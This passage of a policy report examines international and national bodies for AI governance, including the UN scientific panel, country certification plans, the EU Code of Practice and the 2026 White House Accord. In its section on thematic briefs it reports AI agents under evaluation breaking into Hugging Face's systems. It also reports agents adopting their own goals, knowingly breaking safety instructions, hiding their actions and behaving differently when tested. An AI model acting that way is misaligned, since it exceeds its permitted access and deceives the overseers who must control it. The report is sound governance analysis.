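| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC | Governments elect a Bureau, which selects authors | Governments and authors together, for the summary | Hold up a sentence |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government chose the chair | The chair and writers | Advise the chair |
| Morse and colleagues | The UN Secretary-General proposes and 40 states approve | The experts, unless two-thirds of the states overrule them | Add a footnote, or find a two-thirds majority |
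| NeurIPS | The conference | Researchers | Nothing formal |

The groups behind these plans partly overlap in membership and views. Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist, was a core contributor to the Carnegie paper and co-wrote the 40-state plan, and Bommasani praises the IPCC for involving governments. The UN created its own panel in August 2025, as The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the panel's founding resolution vague, which it attributes to governments failing to agree on detailed working rules.

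### Certifying countries instead of companies

Fewer proposals went beyond assessment. The bodies proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included one to build expert consensus and another to set international standards, help states to meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. A French government commission later recommended a World AI Organization with the power to define binding standards.

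The most detailed plan came from a group that Trager led. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. It would work in five steps:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators, drawing on the knowledge of developers and academics.
2. Each participating state writes the standards into its own law. It could, for example, require licences for large training runs, for the companies that carry them out and for big data centres.
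3. The organisation audits the state, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them. National regulators inspect the developers.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.
5. In a stronger version, a state must adopt these trade bans to be certified itself.

Step 5 is meant to solve a familiar problem with treaties. Punishing a rule-breaker burdens the government that does it, so each would rather leave it to another. If every member's law already contains the bans, they apply automatically, and governments have to act to stop them.

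Suppose the standard bars the sale of any model that helps more than 5 in 100 volunteers get into the mock water plant. Country A adopts this rule, but its regulator lets a local developer sell a model that helps 12 in 100. The auditors find that A isn't enforcing the rule, so they withdraw its certificate. Country B then stops importing software built on A's models and stops selling chips to A. A's other software companies lose customers too, so they have a reason to press their government to enforce the rule.

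Aviation has worked partly like this for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's supervision falls below the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Trager and colleagues accept that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess, so the figures are stronger evidence that market pressure changes laws than that it reduces harm.

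The commercial pressure would favour stricter rules, unlike the pressure the SPS Agreement puts on food limits. According to the proposal, existing trade law would allow the bans because it has exceptions for protecting life and health and for national security. Those exceptions don't permit arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, so the organisation would need standards it could apply evenly.

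Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a variant modelled on nuclear regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An international agency would monitor companies and data centres more directly, and only states with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many steps in their supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also easier to track than software, which is the weak point of Trager's import ban because customs officers can't see which model helped to write, for example, an accounting program.

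Belfield's plan relies on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. He accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for the plan.

### Whether the penalties would reach the states that matter

Trade bans work best against a country that needs its partners more than they need it. In AI, that describes most countries but not the United States, which hosts several of the leading developers and designs most of the advanced chips. If it lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up its models and would have few chips to withhold from it. The EU kept its hormone ban despite trade penalties, and the United States would be in a much stronger position.

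Trager and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that if a few key markets left, the stronger version of the scheme could break down in a cascade. To keep powerful states in, they suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This would probably help participation, but it would give the developers' home governments a permanent role in setting the standards meant to constrain them.

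A smaller group of like-minded countries could start without the others. According to the paper, this would be quicker and easier, though outsiders would see the standards as less legitimate. The group could still influence foreign developers that want to sell in those countries if its market is large enough.

Trade secrets are another difficulty. The plan protects them by leaving inspections to each developer's home regulator, so that foreign officials never see how a model works. But setting some standards requires knowledge of frontier AI development. For instance, a threshold based on computing power becomes outdated when someone discovers a more efficient way to train models. The plan suggests borrowing the IAEA's methods for handling secret intelligence, such as private briefings for a few trusted staff.

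They also suggest that the organisation could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reasons, though they admit that such advice may be less persuasive. This might be practical for diplomats, but scientists who endorsed a limit without seeing the evidence would be using their reputation to support a government's claim.

Many states would also have trouble qualifying. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions with some influence over AI, including the EU, Australia, India and Brazil. Eleven had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Of 39 absolute bans in their rules, 27 specified no way to detect a violation. An auditor who looked for real enforcement would have to fail most of these jurisdictions. Under the certification plan, small states could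 ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, but they would still need a law and a regulator able to impose a penalty.

### Setting a limit without an agreed measurement

Auditors also need concrete, measurable norms to check against. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about certification in general, and notes that the EU's technical standards for its AI law were still incomplete in January 2026. Experts don't yet agree on what to measure for frontier AI.

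Computing power is the simplest candidate for a regulatory threshold because a regulator can count it before a model exists. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of a training run large enough to need a licence. GPT-4, released that year, had used about twenty times as much, according to Belfield's figures. Later that year, President Biden's executive order on AI used 10²⁶, a hundred times Trager's figure. Neither figure marks a point at which models become dangerous. Bommasani found that some researchers would use computing power if governments did it carefully, some consider it a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures.

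Testing what a model can do is more direct, but the results must still be translated into estimates of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed risk modeling methods, drew on a workshop with 22 experts, and found no consensus on the state of the art. Yet the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining the term.

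Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers' standard approach has been to break an accident into separate failures, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the backup pump fails 1 time in 100, independently of the pipe, the plant will lose its cooling about once in 100,000 years.

The same method applied to the water-plant case would look like this:

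successful attacks per year = attempts per year × success rate

The invented test gives only the success rate, 12 in 100 with the model and 2 in 100 without it. If 50 untrained people try each year, the model adds 5 successful attacks, and if 5,000 try, it adds 500. Nobody knows the number of attempts, and it may rise once people learn that the model helps. Real plants also change their defences. Jackson and colleagues point to a deeper problem. The nuclear method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to make a complete list.

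This is a serious objection to a numerical limit on risk, but a less serious one to standards in general. The radiation dose limit of 1934 and the Montreal Protocol both came before the scientific evidence was settled. An AI standard could begin with requirements that an auditor can check without an estimate of total harm, such as protecting a model from theft, running specified tests before release and reporting the results. Several of the licence conditions in the certification plan are of this kind.

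Uncertain measurements cause more trouble when trade penalties depend on them. A government that receives disputed advice can wait for better evidence, but one that loses access to foreign markets over a disputed test will probably accuse the auditors of protecting their own industries. Early penalties would be easiest to defend if they applied only to clear failures, such as having no regulator or refusing to run the agreed tests.

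In a less confrontational approach, accredited private auditors would certify AI systems, and other countries would agree to recognise their certificates. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that governments could encourage this by favouring certified systems when they buy AI. This would need no new treaty organisation, but developers would have little reason to take part if they could sell without a certificate, and the auditors would still need an agreed standard.

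Trager's group hoped governments would agree on the structure of the certification regime within six months of a global summit. In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* still treated a binding international agreement, even one limited to the most dangerous uses of AI, as something for the future.

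## The UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a standing group of 40 experts who assess research on AI and report to governments every year. It has much less power than an organisation that certifies countries, and can't set or recommend limits or make developers hand over evidence. Governments don't approve its text, so its members are formally freer than IPCC authors. But critics say the panel has published too little about how it handles conflicts of interest and disagreement.

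### What resolution 79/325 provides

An advisory group to the UN Secretary-General proposed the panel, and governments endorsed the idea in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The terms are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

- The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
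- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints.
- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so.
- The panel synthesises existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also issue shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary.
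- Military uses of AI are outside its scope.
- UN support has to come from existing resources. States, companies and foundations can add voluntary contributions, which must be public.
- The General Assembly may decide at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether these terms continue.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society where the panel presents its report.

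The resolution has no rules on how the panel reaches a conclusion. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC's member governments jointly decide its rules of procedure, whereas the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to devise the panel's rules themselves. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

### Stronger independence clauses and a weaker link to policy

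Negotiators disagreed over the panel's independence from governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a bigger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Protecting the panel from large technology companies had wide support.

CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the draft of 15 May 2025, which proposed a 20-person committee to appoint the panel. States would elect ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General would choose the other ten. The next draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* of 4 June, dropped the committee and left the membership list to the Secretary-General. It had few safeguards, and two weeks later Global Partners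 Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) raised serious concerns about whether the new bodies would be transparent and effective. The United Nations' drafts of 24 June and 17 July, under the same title as the 4 June draft, tightened several clauses.

| Clause | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Adopted 26 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
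| Maximum of two members | No such limit | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Nominations by states | Given due consideration | Given due consideration | Not mentioned | Given due consideration |
| Voluntary contributions | No duty to publish | Public | Public | Public |

Disclosure became compulsory, but the wording of the requirement became less specific. The 4 June draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, while the later texts refer only to "all conflicts of interest". A strict reader could take both phrases to mean the same thing, but a candidate who wants to leave out a borderline interest can now argue that the requirement doesn't cover it.

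The membership limits stop any one country, company or university from dominating the panel, but 20 companies from the same industry, with two employees each, could in principle fill every seat.

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who led the talks, circulated the July text as the final draft and placed it under a "silence procedure", meaning it would go forward unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The General Assembly adopted a different text almost six weeks later, so some states evidently reopened the negotiations. The adopted text restored the nationality limit and the instruction to consider governments' nominations.

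Over the same weeks, the proposals for action by governments themselves became weaker. The 24 June text called for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance that would take the Dialogues into account. In July this became a declaration for governments to negotiate. The adopted text calls only for consultations on "common understandings", as an input to a wider review of the Global Digital Compact.

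### The appointment vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Newsday reported that the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General chose 40.

The General Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour.

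Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

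The resolution gives the panel no power to regulate and bars it from prescribing policy, so the charge that the panel is a regulator doesn't fit. The complaint about how members were selected is more reasonable, because the General Assembly received exactly 40 names for 40 seats and voted on them as a single list. A government that objected to one person could not reject that person alone.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine's delegate described the bank as state-owned and said that Neznamov's links to Russian institutions raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such links but does not disqualify those who have them.

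Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

### A report in three months

The members first met on 3 March 2026. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Over the next three months, the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. These meetings produced the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), released on 1 July. The UN had promised the panel's first annual report for that month, but the panel announced at the launch that its first comprehensive report is now due in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

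The panel says outsiders can check little of developers' safety work. Developers set the levels of risk at which they hold back a model, and there is no standardised evaluation or external verification of those levels. Developers also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent testing like that for drugs and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Testing is also becoming harder, because a model may have memorised published answers or may recognise a test and behave differently.

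The remedies it discusses include keeping test questions private, monitoring models after release, and giving trusted evaluators deeper access to a model's internal workings. It doesn't propose a pass mark, name the evaluators or say which law should require that access. It found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence of how well they work.

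A few passages come close to recommendations. For example, the panel states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that human oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) should become a measurable objective. This is policy advice, but too general for an inspector to check compliance with it.

Three staff members from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report. To protect the panel's independence, they report to the panel on substance and wording, and to the university on administrative matters. They also have to meet the secretariat's timelines and share what they produce. Nine other UN officials served as rapporteurs, but the published note on reporting lines does not cover them. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with technology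 wealth.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the report does not establish the panel's independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They objected that the panel was asking the public to trust it without giving people the means to check, but they did not allege capture.

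The article discloses that Dignum had sat on the advisory group that proposed the panel, and that the website that published the criticism has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

#### Appointments and interests

The panel has a mixed result on appointments, one of the five checks of independence. States appoint the members, but for fixed terms, and the resolution contains no procedure for dismissing a member over an unwelcome finding. Members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission" and promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

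Company ties are harder to dismiss. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company, and the UN's list includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The nationality limit doesn't prevent this because the panel's two Americans are both academics, and the affiliation limit doesn't because the four work for different companies.

The report's passage on open models mentions Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, and employees of all three companies sit on the panel. Any survey of open models would probably include some of these models, but a reader can't tell whether those employees helped write or review the passage.

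Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests in the report. Members do have to disclose any interest that could create a conflict, as the UN says in response, but the resolution doesn't specify who reviews the declarations, whether the public may see them, or what happens if a conflict is serious. The IPCC, by contrast, has a committee that judges its leaders' disclosure forms. The critics want the panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.

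#### Money and staff

The panel named its donors but did not disclose how much they gave, on what conditions, or how much was money rather than help in kind, so outsiders can't judge how badly losing one donor would hurt it. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a mostly admiring Chinese commentary, says that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many institutions meant to serve poorer countries. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced funding, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output.

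They also want a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because ODET, which coordinates the secretariat, has its own policy mandate. Governments had anticipated this problem. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give ODET the secretariat and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. The drafts from 24 June onwards mention an inter-agency working group for this purpose, but ODET became the coordinator anyway. Staff from ITU and UNESCO also work in the secretariat, so the three bodies that reviewed the candidates for the panel now support its members.

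The UN says the secretariat provides the support the panel requests and does not direct its scientific work. This is a useful formal protection, but some of the report's conclusions suit the UN. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help countries pool resources. Both ideas are reasonable, and the members may well have reached them without prompting.

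#### Agenda and text

The panel's main strength is its control over its agenda and text. It chooses the subjects of its briefs, and no government can block a sentence in its reports. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter the findings, as they can with IPCC summaries, but the rules make it fairly clear that they cannot. The General Assembly can hear updates from the co-chairs and give its views up to twice a year, but the resolution gives it no right to approve a report, and the United Nations states that the findings are not subject to its review or approval.

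States have some influence over the panel's calendar because each annual report has to be ready for the Dialogue. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks that member states set.

The critics are more persuasive about disagreement among the members. The panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement, yet its report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The report does include conflicting evidence, such as a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists seven areas in which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. But it does not show where the members themselves disagree, so a reader could not tell if, say, a third of them had doubts about the passages on losing control of AI.

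Tucker and colleagues also object that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. This is debatable, since five of the eight headings in the evidence chapter cover subjects such as language gaps, unequal capacity, disinformation and human rights. But they are right that the panel should explain how it ranks its topics, especially when the ranking resembles the research interests of some prominent members.

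#### Evidence

According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel warns against relying on developers' tests, but its own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. That description is rather broad, since one of their examples, the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months, comes from METR, an outside evaluation group. But the panel's report also cites companies' publications about their own models, and it doesn't explain how the panel allowed for the companies' interest in the results.

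The panel may not have had much choice. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test a model or to see unpublished results. Its reports are therefore likely to lack any evidence that a developer keeps to itself.

The panel's report also overlaps with the other main international assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The panel took its warning about developer goodwill from that report, which Bengio also led. A government that treated the two reports as separate confirmations would count some of the same judgements twice.

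### The Geneva Dialogue and the thematic briefs

The UN timed the preliminary report for the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and expected more than 30 of the panel's members to attend. The Dialogue combines a high-level government segment with thematic discussions open to companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution calls for a summary by the co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador, rather than a negotiated agreement, and the Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement powers.

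Governments had the published report for only five days before the session opened. They also had less of a stake in its findings because there was no approval process like the IPCC's.

The panel's first thematic brief, issued on 21 September, concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

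The panel drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty about one reassuring.

The panel released the brief as an advance unedited version while world leaders were gathering in New York. Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

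Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model and gave too little weight to corporate oversight and liability. The panel did mention the neglected security, so the two sides differ mostly in emphasis. But how the panel describes an accident could affect policy, even if it never recommends a rule. A government that blames the training method will probably look for a technical solution, while one that blames the company may decide that existing liability law is enough.

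According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which a UN library listed on 20 November, the panel found that countries don't need to develop frontier models to benefit from AI. It also found that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data, and that test sets made with native speakers let countries check how a system performs in their own languages.

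In February, China had urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In July, the panel had given the environment, child safety and governance instruments as examples of future briefs, so it evidently changed or added to its plans. It may have judged capacity-building more urgent, but without published criteria for choosing topics, outsiders can't rule out political pressure.

### What separates the panel from a standard-setter

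In the invented water-plant case, the panel could report the 12 in 100 if someone else had run the test and shared the result. It could also note that nobody had repeated the experiment, but it could not write the test or recommend the limit of 5 in 100. A law requiring developers to meet "the thresholds published by the UN panel" would therefore refer to thresholds that don't exist.

Governments also have no duty to act on the panel's findings or to give a reason for ignoring them. By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol must review their limits using their experts' reports, and a WTO member whose rule is stricter than the Codex standard may have to defend it.

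The panel's narrow mandate probably makes its independence easier to protect, because states and companies have less to gain from fighting over a text with no legal effect. But the United States, which hosts several of the leading developers, still objected as if the panel were a regulator. A body that could recommend limits would presumably have met at least as much resistance.

The General Assembly could revisit the mandate during the review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. The draft of 4 June 2025 said the review "shall" cover the panel, but the adopted text says only that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the panel's continuation. The current members' terms run until 11 February 2029, and the resolution doesn't specify what happens to the panel if the Assembly makes no decision.

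## Who wrote frontier AI safety rules in 2025 and 2026

The UN panel can't recommend limits, so others wrote the frontier AI rules of 2025 and 2026. The European Union asked independent experts to draft a code and then approved it. In the United States, the White House let AI companies write most of the rules. China used state-supervised standards committees. Two international groups worked on management standards and testing methods.

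### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

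The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. The work went through these stages:

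1. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, six weeks after the opening meeting.
2. A second draft followed on 19 December 2024, after written comments from participants.
3. A third draft followed on 11 March 2025.
4. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the date set in the Act.
5. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged the code adequate. The duties took effect the next day.

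Developers had better access to the chairs than most participants because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops. Campaign groups objected. The AI Office had a practical reason, since developers would have to carry out the measures, but the workshops gave developers more chances to argue their case. The US government also pressed the Commission in April 2025 to drop the code in its existing form.

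#### What developers won and lost

The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. In the first two drafts, its main list of such risks included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text partly reversed the change. Developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have considerable freedom to decide which ones count.

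The chairs also cut the safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly by merging them.

Developers had less success opposing outside testing. The final code requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce. Developers must also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards when they release it, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

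The code leaves the most important number, the acceptable level of risk, to the developers. Each developer sets its own level, justifies it and describes it in terms of what a model can do. In the water-plant example, one developer could set its limit at 5 successful break-ins per 100 volunteers and another at 15, and both could be following the code. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but it has no common limit to compare the developer's limit with. The chairs therefore wrote a standard for how developers manage risk and left open how much risk is tolerable.

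A common limit would have been hard to defend in 2025 without agreed measurements, and it would have drawn more opposition from developers. The drafts don't show which reason mattered more.

#### Who signed

By 1 August 2025 the Commission had listed 26 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

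Meta is still bound by the law despite refusing the code. From 2 August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that stays out of the code must show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and the Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information. By contrast, developers face no legal consequences for refusing most of the American arrangements described below.

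### A panel that can raise an alarm

The AI Act also provides for a standing scientific panel. Its members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, a stricter rule than the UN panel's. A March 2025 Commission regulation allowed up to 60 members, and applications closed that September.

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

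If a university team finds that a model on sale in Europe helps 12 in 100 volunteers get into a mock water plant, the UN panel could only report the result. The EU panel could also send an alert about that model to an authority that can withdraw it.

However, the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, because under the Act it "may" use its powers but isn't required to. It also doesn't have to publish reasons if it declines, so it has no duty to adopt or explain. The Commission selects the panel's members and the AI Office runs the panel's secretariat, which would give the Commission some means of keeping the panel quiet if it wanted to.

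The panel advises on evaluation methods and on which models to classify as risky, and it warns about risks. The EU gave the job of writing the code to a different group of independent experts, and that job was temporary. Neither group has a continuing role in recommending limits.

### The committee that writes European standards

Technical standards could eventually displace the code. Under the Act, following the code helps a developer show that it complies, but only a harmonised standard gives the legal presumption of compliance that European courts have examined. If there were a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, most developers would probably come to prefer it.

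The committee most likely to write it is JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on the results. Groups representing consumers and workers can take part but can't vote, much like observers at Codex.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that about 55 per cent of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. That share doesn't measure influence, and a consultant may have no AI developers as clients. But a large company can more easily afford to send an engineer to years of meetings than a university department can.

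So far, JTC 21 has worked mainly on standards for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, and the work is late. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on shortcuts, one of which lets some drafts skip the final vote. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. If JTC 21 took over the frontier rules on the same terms, drafting would move from 13 experts the Commission picked for their independence to a committee in which more than half the members may come from business.

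### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

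The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. The White House published them on X, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
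| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A published plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Minimum internal standards" for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a compliance review by independent members of its board |

The fourth promise requires each company to have its own "internal" minimum standards, which strongly suggests that the companies are writing them. None of the five promises gives the job to a government agency or an outside body, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards.

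Oddly, the companies must also hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit against a company's own standard can still catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it can't reveal that the rules are too weak unless the auditor has something else to compare them with.

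Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Evidence on sponsored drug studies suggests that such ties matter even when the work looks competent.

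#### Where scientists come in

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, consists of officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

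This is the clearest place for scientific advice in the American arrangement, but the council is not independent by the five checks. The president appoints its members, and his March 2026 appointees included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies both signed the accord. The companies' deadline for their minimum standards is also about two weeks before the task force's deadline, so the advice may come too late to shape the first version.

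In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making these decisions in closed meetings without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Company executives are making many of these political decisions and have a direct financial interest in them.

### A standards authority run by developers

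Three of the signatories want a common standard and plan to write it through a body of their own. The original idea was closer to a public regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought industry and government could soon converge on the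 idea.

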